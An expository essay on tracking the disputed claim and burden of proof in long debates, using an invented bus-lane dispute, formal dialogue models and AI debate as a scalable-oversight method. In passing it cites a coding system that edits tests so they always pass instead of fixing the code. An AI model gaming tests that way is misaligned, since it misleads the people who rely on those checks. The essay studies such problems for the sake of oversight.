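# Can language models keep track of the claim and the burden of proof in long debates?

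## What a debater, judge or mediator has to keep track of

To follow a debate, a person has to know what proposition is in dispute and which side has to prove it. In long debates, people often lose track of both. Philosophers and lawyers have worked on this problem for centuries. It now matters for large language models too, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they argue with people and with each other, decide which side is right, and restate the views of people who disagree.

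An invented dispute shows how the claim and the burden of proof become hard to track. Ana and Ben live near a main road where the council has put in a bus lane. Ana says that the new lane cut average journey times (turn 1). Ben doubts it and asks how she knows (turn 2). Ana answers that buses now take 14 minutes to travel the length of the road, down from 18 (turn 3). Ben replies that most people on that road drive, and the cars have lost a lane, but he will accept her claim if she can show him a figure for all travellers together (turn 4). Ana grants that car trips now take 13 minutes, up from 12, but says that three in ten travellers went by bus in a council count from one week in May, which puts the average at 13.3 minutes, down from 13.8 (turn 5). Ben says that one week proves nothing and that he now wants a full year (turn 6). Ana says that nobody can deny that the buses are quicker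 (turn 7). Ben calls it absurd to claim that everybody gets to work sooner, since his sister drives and gets there later (turn 8). Ana mentions that the street is safer for cyclists (turn 9). Ben says she still hasn't shown that the lane was worth the money (turn 10).

A passer-by who joined them at turn 10 would suppose that they were arguing about value for money and that Ana was losing. She never said the lane was worth the money. What she did say has a fair argument behind it from turn 5, and Ben's only answer was to ask for more data. (A sharper critic would have asked whether three in ten also took the bus before the lane opened, since the 13.8 depends on it.)

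The passer-by would have needed to do three things. The first is to name the original claim, meaning the proposition the dispute began with, at the scope and strength at which Ana first asserted it. She spoke of average times, which cover more than bus times but don't imply that everybody's time fell, and "cut" means that the lane caused the change. The second is to say who must prove what. The third is to notice a claim shift, which is any replacement of the original claim by a different one, whether or not anybody points it out. A listener can have one of these abilities and lack another. They might recite turn 1 word for word and still think that Ben has to prove the lane slowed people down, or they might know that Ana has to prove her claim but let her do it with bus times alone.

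A claim is a proposition that a speaker puts forward as true. A reason is a proposition offered in support of a claim, like the bus times at turn 3. A rebuttal is an argument against a claim, or against the step from a reason to a claim. Ben's rebuttal at turn 4 attacks the step from buses to travellers in general, not the bus times. A speaker makes a concession by accepting something that helps the other side, as Ana does with the car times, and a retraction by withdrawing an earlier assertion. Nobody retracts anything in the ten turns, and that is a large part of the trouble, because by turn 7 Ana seems to have stopped defending her claim without giving it up. Formal systems do not allow this. In the rules of *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a running record of each speaker's commitments marks the first claim as the initial one, and the dialogue ends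 when the speaker who made it retracts it or the opponent concedes it.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a proposition or lose the point. Ordinarily, whoever asserts something must prove it. Van Eemeren and Garssen make this one of ten rules for reasonable discussion in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (2023), where people who advance a standpoint may not refuse to defend it when asked. If Ana had answered turn 2 with "take it from me, I ride that bus every day", she would have broken the rule by offering a personal guarantee instead of a defence. Ben only expresses doubt at turn 2, so he has nothing to prove. At turn 4 he asserts that most people on the road drive, and he would have had to support that if Ana had challenged it. Because the burden attaches to each proposition, both people in a dispute can have one at the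 same time.

Ordinary people seem to share this norm. The same article reports a research project from 1996 to 2008 in which participants read short dialogues and rated contributions from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Of 24 types of fallacy, all but one scored below the midpoint, while participants generally rated the sound counterparts as reasonable. The tests covered refusals to defend a standpoint but not attacks on a standpoint the other party never put forward, so the evidence is better for the burden of proof than for claim shifts.

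Lawyers have taken the idea further, because a court has to reach a decision even when nobody has made a good case. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor separate a burden of production from a burden of persuasion. The burden of production is to offer enough evidence to put a fact in issue. The standard is low, sometimes only a "scintilla", and a party who doesn't meet it loses the point as a matter of law. The burden of persuasion is to convince whoever decides the facts to the required standard of proof, which is more probable than not in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. The court checks this once, after all the evidence is in. In their later slides, *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018), they reduce the two burdens to two questions: who loses if nobody provides any evidence for the point, and who loses in the end if the evidence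 is balanced?

Ana met a burden of production at turn 3, but the burden of persuasion stays with her to the end. A listener who finishes evenly divided should therefore say that she has not made her case (the default verdict, in judging terms), but should not say that the lane made journeys longer. Prakken and Sartor point out that a fact finder who is not convinced that a statement is true need not be convinced that it is false. "The lane made journeys longer" is a separate claim, which Ben would have to prove if he asserted it.

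The two burdens can also fall on different people. In Prakken and Sartor's civil example, a plaintiff proves that the defendant accepted an offer, and the defendant answers that she was insane at the time. She must both produce evidence of insanity and persuade the court of it, so she loses if the evidence on that point is balanced. In a murder trial, the accused need only produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defence. Suppose Ben had said that traffic sped up because nearby roadworks ended the week the lane opened. He would have to prove this on the civil pattern, but on the criminal pattern he would need only a little evidence, and Ana would then have to rule the roadworks out. No statute determines which pattern applies to an argument between neighbours, and *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*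 (2010) describes an ongoing dispute over how far, if at all, the legal methods apply to conversation. The question "Who has the burden of proof?" therefore has a clear answer at turn 2 but a debatable one for the roadworks, and a fair test of language models has to stick to clear cases or state its rule in advance.

### How the claim shifts

It helps to sort claim shifts by who makes them.

| Who | What happens | In the bus-lane dispute |
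|---|---|---|
| Defender | Narrows the claim | Ana says she only meant the morning rush hour |
| Defender | Widens the claim | Ana says that bus lanes cut journey times everywhere |
| Defender | Swaps the claim | Ana argues that the lane was a good idea |
| Defender | Retreats to a safer claim | "The buses are quicker" (turn 7) |
| Critic | Attacks a distorted version (straw man) | "Everybody gets to work sooner" (turn 8) |
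| Critic | Raises the demand after Ana meets it (moving the goalposts) | A year of data in place of the figure he asked for (turn 6) |
| Either | Changes the subject | Cyclists' safety (turn 9), value for money (turn 10) |
| Third party | Restates the claim at a different scope or strength | A chairman sums up the question as whether the lane "works" |

Shackel (2005), in *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology*, called this pattern of retreating to a safer claim a motte and bailey doctrine, after the medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and a defensible tower (the motte). The speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenge ends. The retreat at turn 7 does little damage unless Ana later says "so, as we agreed, the lane cut average journey times", having defended only the claim about buses. To catch her,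 a listener must remember the bold claim, the modest one and the order in which they came. In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel insists that the doctrine cannot be a fallacy, because it is a body of propositions and only arguments can be fallacious. Its supporters can also divide the claims between them, with one advancing the bold claim while another defends the modest one. In a debate with several speakers, a record of who said what may therefore show nobody contradicting themselves, even though the group as a whole asserts a claim it hasn't defended.

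Douglas Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, takes three conditions for a straw man from the logicians Johnson and Blair: one arguer attributes a position to the other, the other's real position is different, and the first arguer criticises the attributed position as though the other held it. Turn 8 meets all three. In Walton's example, an opponent accuses a moderate environmentalist of wanting to abolish private property and all manufacturing. Whether this is a straw man depends on what the environmentalist said earlier, and Walton treats a speaker's exact words, in context, as the ultimate evidence. A judge with only a summary of turn 1 may be unable to tell whether Ben has distorted it. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes an "iron man" fallacy, in which someone wrongly makes an argument out to be stronger than it was, and a polite mediator could easily commit it.

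Moving the goalposts changes the standard of proof without changing the words of the claim. It belongs in the table because Ana now has to defend something stronger than what she and Ben agreed to test. Sources use the term differently. Skeptical Science, a website on climate science denial, uses it for a critic who gets the evidence they requested and then demands more, while Palomar College's *Rhetorical Ploys* uses it for a defender who escapes refutation by stating a new position. A debater can also change the subject in several ways. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will produce fallacies on request, separates whataboutism, which points to some other wrongdoing, from the red herring, which brings in an irrelevant or loosely related topic.

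How these labels are grouped affects what a test can measure. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) was a competition to detect propaganda techniques in news articles. The organizers put straw man, red herring and whataboutism under a single label because each was rare and all three divert attention from the actual argument. That was sensible for their purpose, but a system can score well on that label by spotting digressions, without comparing a restated claim with the original.

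Some shifts in a claim are proper, and one is required. Van Eemeren and Garssen's rules forbid a speaker to maintain a standpoint after an inconclusive defence, so if the council's count had failed to support Ana's claim, she would have had to withdraw or weaken it. A speaker who does this should say so. If Ana said, "I take back the average, but I still say the buses are quicker", Ben could accept the smaller claim, and both would know that she had dropped the larger one.

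Clarification is harder to judge. Ana's "average journey times" could mean the average per traveller, which fell by half a minute, or the average per vehicle, which rose from about 12.1 minutes to 13.0 because there was only one bus to every fifty cars. Nobody would have objected if she had said "per traveller" at turn 1. Saying it only after seeing the figure per vehicle looks like a retreat, and two careful judges might disagree about whether it is one. Ben's demand for a year of data could also be fair, for example if the week in May was a school holiday, but he would have to give that reason for going back on his offer at turn 4.

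### AI debate, argument mining and the three roles

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, which is a weaker or less informed person or model, decides between them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) illustrates the problem with a coding system that edits the tests so that they always pass instead of fixing the program. An opposing debater would have every reason to point this out. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer without an opponent. In most of these experiments, the disputed claim needs little tracking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater a written statement to defend and three turns of 100 words, and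 asked the judge to choose between the two statements. They also kept the claim fixed by requiring debaters to hold a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on a shared position and express it in different words.

*AMELIA* (2025) describes argument mining as a field that aims to automatically identify and structure arguments in ordinary language, mainly by finding claims and premises and classifying the relations between them. For the bus-lane dispute, the result might be an argument graph with an arrow of support from turn 3 to turn 1 and an arrow of attack from turn 4. Even this small graph takes some interpretation, since Ben never says outright that bus times don't show anything about the average. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the task to implicit premises and context. A correct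 graph would give a listener most of what they need to see that turns 9 and 10 connect to nothing Ana claimed, but it wouldn't show who loses if the arguments balance.

A model can face these problems as a debater, a judge or a mediator. A debater has to keep its own claim fixed, answer what the opponent actually said, and object when the claim shifts, though it may also benefit from a shift of its own that nobody notices. A judge has to give a verdict on the original claim, not on whatever the parties were discussing last. A mediator need not give a verdict, but has to restate what the parties say, and each restatement can shift the claim by accident. Good restatements can shorten a dispute a great deal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models reduce a complex disagreement to a simpler crux that a weaker judge can verify. In Ana and Ben's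 dispute, the crux is whether more than one traveller in five goes by bus. If so, and if that share has not changed, the average time per traveller fell, because buses are four minutes faster and cars only one minute slower. A mediator who told them this at turn 6 would have made the later turns unnecessary.

### Why a long argument is harder than a long document

A fact in a long text, such as the 18 minutes the buses used to take, stays the same wherever the reader starts, but the standing of a claim changes as a debate goes on. A model that finds turn 1 and quotes it exactly still has to work out whether Ana later narrowed her claim, defended it or took it back. Some of what it needs isn't stated anywhere in the text, such as that Ana never retracted her claim or that Ben never dealt with the council's figure. Nearly every turn also makes sense as a reply to the one before it. *Strategic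 Dialogue Assessment* (2025), a study of courtroom questioning, notes that on many theories a response is coherent if it connects with its neighbours, even if it fails to address the question under discussion. Checking each reply only against the last one will therefore miss many shifts.

Long conversations cause difficulties even when nobody disagrees. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which performance across six tasks fell by 39% on average when users revealed the task piece by piece. It attributes the drop to premature answers and too much reliance on earlier turns. Training can repair much of this. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of the performance they achieve when given all the information at once. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a cruder remedy,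 deleting the model's own earlier replies, restored part of the lost performance on mathematics problems. A debater cannot use that remedy because it has to stand by its earlier statements.

An opponent makes keeping track harder because they have something to gain from confusion. The closest measurements come from outside debate. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that models which had first declined to pick an answer switched to a later suggestion about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A debater with that habit would give up a sound claim as readily as an unsound one. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), models narrated an interactive story and had to keep to facts and commitments fixed earlier. The best of the six, GPT-5.2, was still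 consistent after 20 turns in 42% of runs. Stronger models have come out since, and narrating a story differs from arguing, but the narrators' task was easier in one way, because they were given their commitments at the start, while Ana and Ben's listener has to work them out from the conversation.

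## Formal rules for recording claims and passing the burden

The passer-by at turn 10 would have done better with a written record of what Ana and Ben had each claimed and which challenges nobody had answered. Theorists of argument have been designing such records for more than fifty years. They treat a dispute as a game in which every remark is a move of a known type. A set of rules, called a formal dialogue model, fixes which moves a player may make, how each move changes the record, and when the game ends. Medieval logicians had their own versions, but according to *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), the modern study probably began with two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971.

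### Commitment stores and types of dialogue

Hamblin gave each speaker a commitment store, a public record of what that speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. He held that our words commit us whether or not we believe them, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001) take up this point in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty but pleads innocent is committed to his innocence. This is useful with language models because people can hold a model to what it wrote without first settling what it believes, or whether it believes anything.

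A speaker doesn't have to defend every entry in their store. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe separated assertions, which a speaker must defend, from concessions, which a speaker only lets the other side use. Ana's turn 5 contains both. She concedes that car trips now take a minute longer, and Ben can't ask her to prove that concession. But she also uses the figure in her average, which makes it a premise of her own argument, so Ben can ask her to prove it there. Walton and Krabbe also required a retraction to be effective, meaning that a speaker can't withdraw a proposition that their remaining commitments still imply. Ana couldn't retract "the average fell" while remaining committed to the two averages.

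The same two authors sorted dialogues into six types by purpose. In a persuasion dialogue, people try to resolve a difference of opinion. In a deliberation they try to decide what to do, and in a negotiation they try to reach a deal when their interests conflict. The other types are information-seeking, inquiry (which aims at shared knowledge) and the quarrel, which Prakken describes as a verbal substitute for a fight.

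The type of dialogue matters because burdens of proof differ by type. According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, nobody has a burden of proof at the start of a deliberation, because the proposals only emerge from the discussion, and negotiation seems to have no overall burden. A conversation can also shift from one type to another. In the article's example, two cyclists are deliberating at a fork in the path. One says that there is construction on the left-hand path and the other denies it, which starts a persuasion dialogue within their deliberation. This shift is acceptable because they need to settle that fact before they can choose a route.

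Ben's turn 10 shifts in the opposite direction, from persuasion about whether the lane cut journey times to deliberation about whether it was worth the money, which is a question of what the council should spend. Ana had a thesis to prove in the first conversation but has put forward nothing in the second. A listener who misses the shift will still assign her the burden of proof.

### Moves, replies and status

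Most models of persuasion use the same handful of moves. Here *p* and *q* stand for any propositions.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | Asserts *p* | Adds *p* | why *p* | concede *p* |
| why *p* | Asks for reasons for *p* | None | *p* since *q* | retract *p* |
| *p* since *q* | Gives *q* as a reason for *p* | Adds *q* (and *p*, in Prakken's own system) | why *q*, or a counterargument | concede *q*, or sometimes *p* |
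| concede *p* | Accepts *p* | Adds *p* | None | None |
| retract *p* | Withdraws *p* | Removes *p* | None | None |

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes a system in which every move after the first must reply to an earlier move by the other side, either attacking it or surrendering to it. The earlier move need not be the latest one, so players can go back and try a second answer to an old challenge, or leave an objection unanswered for a time.

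Each move is either "in" or "out". A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has replied to is therefore in, and anyone can determine the status of the other moves by working backwards from the latest replies. The proponent (whoever made the opening claim) is winning while that claim is in, and the opponent is winning while it is out.

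In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that his car is safe, Olga asks why, and Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga answers that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology, and Olga then says that the car isn't safe anyway because its top speed is very high. Nobody has answered the point about speed, so it is "in", and that makes the airbag argument "out". Olga's "why" then has no successful answer, so Paul's claim is also "out", even though Olga never responded to his point about newspapers.

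Prakken defines an attacking move as relevant if it changes the status of the opening claim, and a surrender as relevant if an attack in its place would have done so. If Olga had gone on to defend the newspapers after bringing up the speed, her move would have been irrelevant because Paul's claim was already out. In the stricter version of the game, only relevant moves are legal. The losing player always has the turn and keeps it until they change the opening claim's status or have no legal move left.

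Formal rules can precisely define the tactical burden, which is the need to answer at a given moment or else be losing. Prakken calls it a burden to attack, and it falls on whoever is currently losing. It can shift to the other side at every turn, whereas the burden of proving the opening claim stays with the person who made it.

A player can be winning in this sense and still be wrong. Prakken proved that the status of the opening claim matches what follows logically from the arguments the players have successfully defended, but only if nobody has surrendered anything and the players have made every counterargument their stated premises allow. Real debaters miss counterarguments and concede points unnecessarily, so the player who is ahead on the record may not have the better case.

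### The bus-lane dispute under the rules

Under these rules, turn 6 of Ana and Ben's exchange counts as a challenge to Ana's unstated premise that the week in May was typical.

| Turn | Move | Replies to | New in the speaker's store | Ana's opening claim | Tactical burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: claim that the lane cut average journey times | – | The claim | In | Ben |
| 2 | Ben: why? | 1 | Nothing | Out | Ana |
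| 3 | Ana: since buses take 14 minutes, down from 18 | 2 | Bus times | In | Ben |
| 4 | Ben: bus times don't settle it, since most people drive and cars have lost a lane | 3 | Most people drive; cars have lost a lane | Out | Ana |
| 5 | Ana: since the average for all travellers fell from 13.8 to 13.3 minutes | 2 | Car times, the bus share, both averages, a typical week | In | Ben |
| 6 | Ben: why think the week was typical? | 5 | Nothing | Out | Ana |
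| 7 | Ana: the buses are quicker | No legal target | – | Out | Ana |
| 8 | Ben: not everybody gets to work sooner | No legal target | – | Out | Ana |
| 9 | Ana: the street is safer for cyclists | No legal target | – | Out | Ana |
| 10 | Ben: why was it worth the money? | No legal target | – | Out | Ana |

At turn 5 Ana leaves Ben's objection to the bus times unanswered and gives a second, better answer to his original "why", so her first argument can stay out without harming her. Nothing after turn 6 changes the record. Turn 7 would have to be another answer to "why", but Ana already gave that answer at turn 3, and the rules bar a player from making the same reply to the same move twice. Turn 8 argues against a proposition about everybody, but Ana's store contains no such proposition. At turn 10 Ben challenges a proposition that Ana never put forward, and in the stricter game it would not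 have been his turn.

So the passer-by was right that Ana was losing at turn 10, but for the wrong reason. She owes Ben an answer about a week in May.

The philosopher Mackenzie published a looser system in 1979. It lets a player make an unrelated claim or challenge at almost any time, so turns 7 to 10 would all be legal. A lot of later work, including the DE model for debates between people and computers, borrows its moves. Mackenzie also wanted silence to count as consent, so a claim commits the hearer until the hearer challenges it. Prakken points out that a challenge also commits the hearer to the challenged proposition. Ben's turn 10 would therefore add "the lane was worth the money" to Ana's store, where it would stay until she retracted it. The rule is meant to stop circular arguments, but here it would create a claim shift and record the new claim as Ana's own view.

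Prakken's tighter rules have gaps too. Their language has no move for a conditional promise, so the record omits Ben's promise at turn 4 to accept the claim if Ana produced a figure for all travellers, and doesn't show that he later changed what he required. A more careful clerk could enter the promise in Ben's store as an if-then statement. Once Ben accepted Ana's figure, Walton and Krabbe's rules would require him to concede her claim or openly take back the promise.

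Relevance in this sense also ignores content, so the rule catches a change of subject that stands alone but can miss one presented as a reason. Prakken's example is "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", which might well count as relevant. Similarly, if Ana had said at turn 9 that the lane cut journey times *since* the street is safer for cyclists, she would have been answering turn 2. Her claim would then have been back in until Ben objected, unless the underlying logic rejected the argument.

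A speaker who retreats has another loophole. Replies affect only one line of the argument, while commitments cover all of it, and Prakken shows a game in which a player retracts a premise in one line but can still defend it in another. He suggests a convention that bars players from taking up a proposition again once they have retracted it. This would stop a motte-and-bailey speaker from returning to the bold claim only if they had openly withdrawn it, which such speakers seldom do.

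Ben's turn 6 raises a more serious difficulty. He put Ana behind just by asking a question, without giving any reason to doubt the week in May. He could do the same to each of her later answers. Prakken calls this filibustering and mentions two remedies. The players can agree beforehand on facts that neither may question, or a third party can reverse the burden after a challenge, so that Ben would have to argue that the week was untypical.

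### How strong a case has to be

Whether an argument is in or out depends on whether it has survived, but a court also needs to know whether it is strong enough. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) presents a model for assessing this, along with a working program. Carneades takes an argument graph and a standard of proof for each statement in it, and works out which statements are acceptable. It has no rules about whose turn it is.

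An argument is defensible, in their terms, when all its premises hold. They define three standards:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- **Best argument:** some defensible argument for the statement outranks every defensible argument against it.
- **Dialectical validity:** at least one defensible argument supports the statement and no argument against it is defensible.

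A statement that meets one of these standards also meets the weaker ones above it. Under the first standard, a statement and its opposite can both be acceptable, because each may have some support. Gordon and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the other two.

Their worked example is a murder trial in which the accused pleads self-defence. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the accused with a knife. Another testifies that the accused had time to run away. Nobody has ranked the two testimonies. Self-defence meets the scintilla standard because one defensible argument supports it. It fails the best-argument standard because that argument does not outrank the one against it. The plea therefore fails in a civil case about the same killing, where the defendant has to persuade the court of self-defence. They use a different test for the criminal trial, under which the plea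 succeeds unless the argument against it outranks the argument for it. Since neither argument outranks the other, the plea succeeds there.

Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any of their standards adequately captures a legal one, and they leave "beyond reasonable doubt" to later research. Their model also needs someone outside it to rank the arguments. In a trial the jury does this, and a program that applied the standards without a jury would need somebody else to do it.

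Formal rules also address whether a critic can shift the burden of proof just by asking a question, such as whether an expert witness is reliable. Some theorists think the argument then fails until its author answers. Others think the critic must give some evidence before the author has to reply. The Carneades model allows both by dividing premises into three kinds. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then needs support. An exception would defeat the argument, but only once the critic supports it.

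How to classify a premise is a matter of policy, and Gordon and colleagues favour putting the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. They treat an expert's unreliability as an exception because it is easier to produce one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove there have been none. The same reasoning would make "that week in May was unusual" an exception, since Ben could easily point to a school holiday or a closed bridge, while Ana can hardly show that nothing odd happened. Under this policy, turn 6 has no effect, Ana's argument from turn 5 still stands, and she is ahead at turn 10. Prakken's rules gave the opposite result. Both results are legitimate, so anyone who asks a language model which side has to answer at turn 10 needs to specify the policy.

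### Where burdens come from

Argumentation theorists agree that Ana owes Ben a reason at turn 2. They disagree about why, and the disagreement affects harder cases.

In pragma-dialectics, the approach of van Eemeren and his colleagues, a speaker takes on the burden of proof by asserting something, which is why Ana could not have answered turn 2 with "take it from me". Van Eemeren and Houtlosser justify this burden on purely practical grounds. A critical discussion is meant to test standpoints, and it can do so only if somebody has to defend them. The burden lasts until the speaker has successfully defended the standpoint or retracted it. It does not cover statements that both sides accept as a starting point, and it makes no sense to demand a second defence against the same opponent from the same starting point.

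On this account the burden of proof never passes to the other side. Once Ana has given a decent argument at turn 5, Ben has to do something if he wants to go on, but he has no thesis to prove. Some theorists would say that the burden of proof has shifted to Ben, but van Eemeren and Houtlosser call it a "shift of initiative". If Ben had asserted that the lane made journeys longer, the dispute would be what they call "mixed". Each side would then have the burden of proving its own standpoint, and they would have to settle who should go first.

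Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, traces the burden of proof to the dialogue as a whole. He defines a burden as how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other, which the participants ideally settle at the outset. Smaller burdens then arise at particular moves, such as when somebody makes an assertion. The burden also depends on the type of dialogue. It is equal when two people defend opposite theses, but falls entirely on the person with the thesis when the other only doubts it. Safety can also matter, even when nobody has asserted anything. For example, a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should presume that it is.

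Walton's most striking case is a Canadian television programme called *The Great Debate*. The audience voted before and after, and the debater who had gained the most support won. If the plausibility of the proponent's thesis goes from *x* to *y*, and that of the respondent's from *u* to *z*, the proponent wins when

(*y* − *x*) > (*z* − *u*).

Suppose the plausibility of the proponent's thesis rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the respondent's stays at 0.7. Under Walton's rule, the proponent wins because its thesis gained more, even though the respondent's is still more plausible. Walton counts a fall as zero, and if neither side gains anything, neither has met its burden. A judge who compared only the final values would apply a different burden to the same speeches and choose the respondent.

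In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue that textbook fallacies such as the argument from ignorance can be strong or weak depending on their content, and they offer a Bayesian theory of that strength. In a Bayesian calculation, evidence multiplies the odds. A listener might think there is a 50% chance that the lane cut average times, and judge that Ana's figures are four times as likely if it did as if it didn't. The odds then go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%, without anyone being assigned a burden of proof.

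Someone who has to act needs a threshold for how sure to be. If scrapping a good lane would do three times as much harm as keeping a bad one, the council should scrap the lane only when it is more than 75% sure that the lane is bad. The people who want it gone then carry the burden of proof, regardless of who spoke first. When people only want to know how strongly to believe something, no particular threshold may matter, and Hahn and Oaksford have accused argumentation theorists of a "hasty transference" of the burden of proof from law to ordinary talk.

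*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* answers them with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if persuaded that the investment is profitable, so if M stays in doubt, B wins without having to argue. A clearly bears the risk of failing to persuade, even though no court is involved. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks burdens exist only in law, but it is a weaker reply to Hahn and Oaksford's distinction, because M has a decision to make.

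Arguments from ignorance show the difference between the accounts more clearly. In one of Walton's cases, a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy, and the investigators conclude that he isn't one. A Bayesian can explain why this is reasonable without a burden of proof, since a thorough search would probably have found evidence if he were one. In another case, a customer without a receipt says that she left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but the cleaner's books have no record of it. The judge finds for the cleaner. Walton says it would be a fallacy for her to argue that she must have left the dress because the cleaner can't prove otherwise. The burden of proof explains the ruling here, because even a judge who thought the two stories equally likely would have to rule against her.

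The Bayesian account therefore seems right for a reader deciding how much to believe, and Walton's for a judge who has to name a winner. Pragma-dialectics is the best guide to what the debaters owe each other during the debate. A model may have to act as reader, judge or debater, and an instruction to "say who has the burden of proof" doesn't specify which role it should take.

### How well the rules fit ordinary talk

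Formal dialogue models have trouble even with tidy examples. Prakken tried to fit the nine remarks between Paul and Olga into several earlier systems, and none reproduced them naturally. In Walton and Krabbe's system, once Olga grants that the car has an airbag, she must also accept or challenge the unstated premise that a car with an airbag is safe. If she accepts it, she has to accept Paul's claim, because the system's logic cannot express "usually". In one protocol by researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, two people could hardly exchange arguments for and against the same claim. Earlier systems from the same group avoided this, but they let uncooperative players make many irrelevant moves. Prakken's own rules do better, but they still require speakers to state every premise of an argument, and they don't let Olga say "it isn't safe" first and give her reasons later.

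Cross-examination fits badly for another reason. In one of his examples, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him that day. The prosecutor asks the witness whether he is a student, and then whether that day fell in the summer holiday. The witness says yes to both. The attack becomes clear only when the prosecutor then asks, "Aren't all students away in the summer?" A strict relevance rule would have stopped the prosecutor at the first question. A judge who treats every unconnected remark as a change of subject will make the same mistake.

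Critics also object that people in conversation rarely agree beforehand on an issue, let alone on a standard of proof. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that we can't call a remark irrelevant without an issue for it to be irrelevant to, and that an analyst can infer an unstated issue from the context and the speakers' roles. The first point is convincing, but the second assumes that different analysts would infer the same issue. That is doubtful for a conversation like Ana and Ben's if one analyst starts reading at turn 8. Walton makes the more modest claim that reasoned dialogue is an idealized profile against which to measure real arguments. On that view, a poor fit may be informative, as it was at turns 7 to 10.

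The theory also leaves open what a critic must provide. Most of these models let a critic ask "why?" without giving grounds, but in ordinary talk a doubt can itself be unclear, puzzling or out of place. Van Laar and Krabbe ask to what extent a critic must then clarify the doubt, or even argue for it, and call this obligation a burden of criticism. Ben's demand for a full year of data would be an obvious candidate for this burden.

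All of these systems work on propositions that somebody has already extracted from the conversation. Much can go wrong at that stage, and the rules may then be applied correctly to a claim that nobody made. If the record-keeper enters turn 1 as "journeys got quicker", which Ana never claimed, her remark about the buses at turn 7 looks like a restatement of her claim, and Ben's sister at turn 8 looks like a fair counterexample.

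## What the theory of AI debate assumes about the disputed claim

In AI debate as its inventors described it, nobody needs to keep a record of commitments. The two debaters narrow the dispute until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. Mathematicians have proved that the truth wins under several versions of these rules. Their proofs assume that the last small point is still relevant to the original claim.

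### A dispute that narrows to one point

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which system gave more information that was true and useful. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs testing.

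"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists all the facts about beaches and weather. If both debaters are strong, they will have followed the most contentious line of argument, so its outcome is evidence about all the lines they left out.

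A debater who openly switches to a new answer loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any unanswered.

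Counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six, and has to say how many are in each half. The debater correctly puts four in 1–8, so it must claim three in 9–16, where there are only two (11 and 13). The opponent picks that half. The debater splits it again and has to place the extra prime in one of the new halves, say 13–16. After two more rounds, the debater is claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Four halvings settle a question about 16 numbers, and 30 would settle a question about a billion numbers.

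Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem by replacing the judge with a fast computer program *H*, which outputs 1 if it sides with the first debater. For a question *q* and a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if

there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every". With perfect play, debates of moderate length can answer any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a single proposed solution is limited to the class NP, which most experts believe is much smaller. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy.

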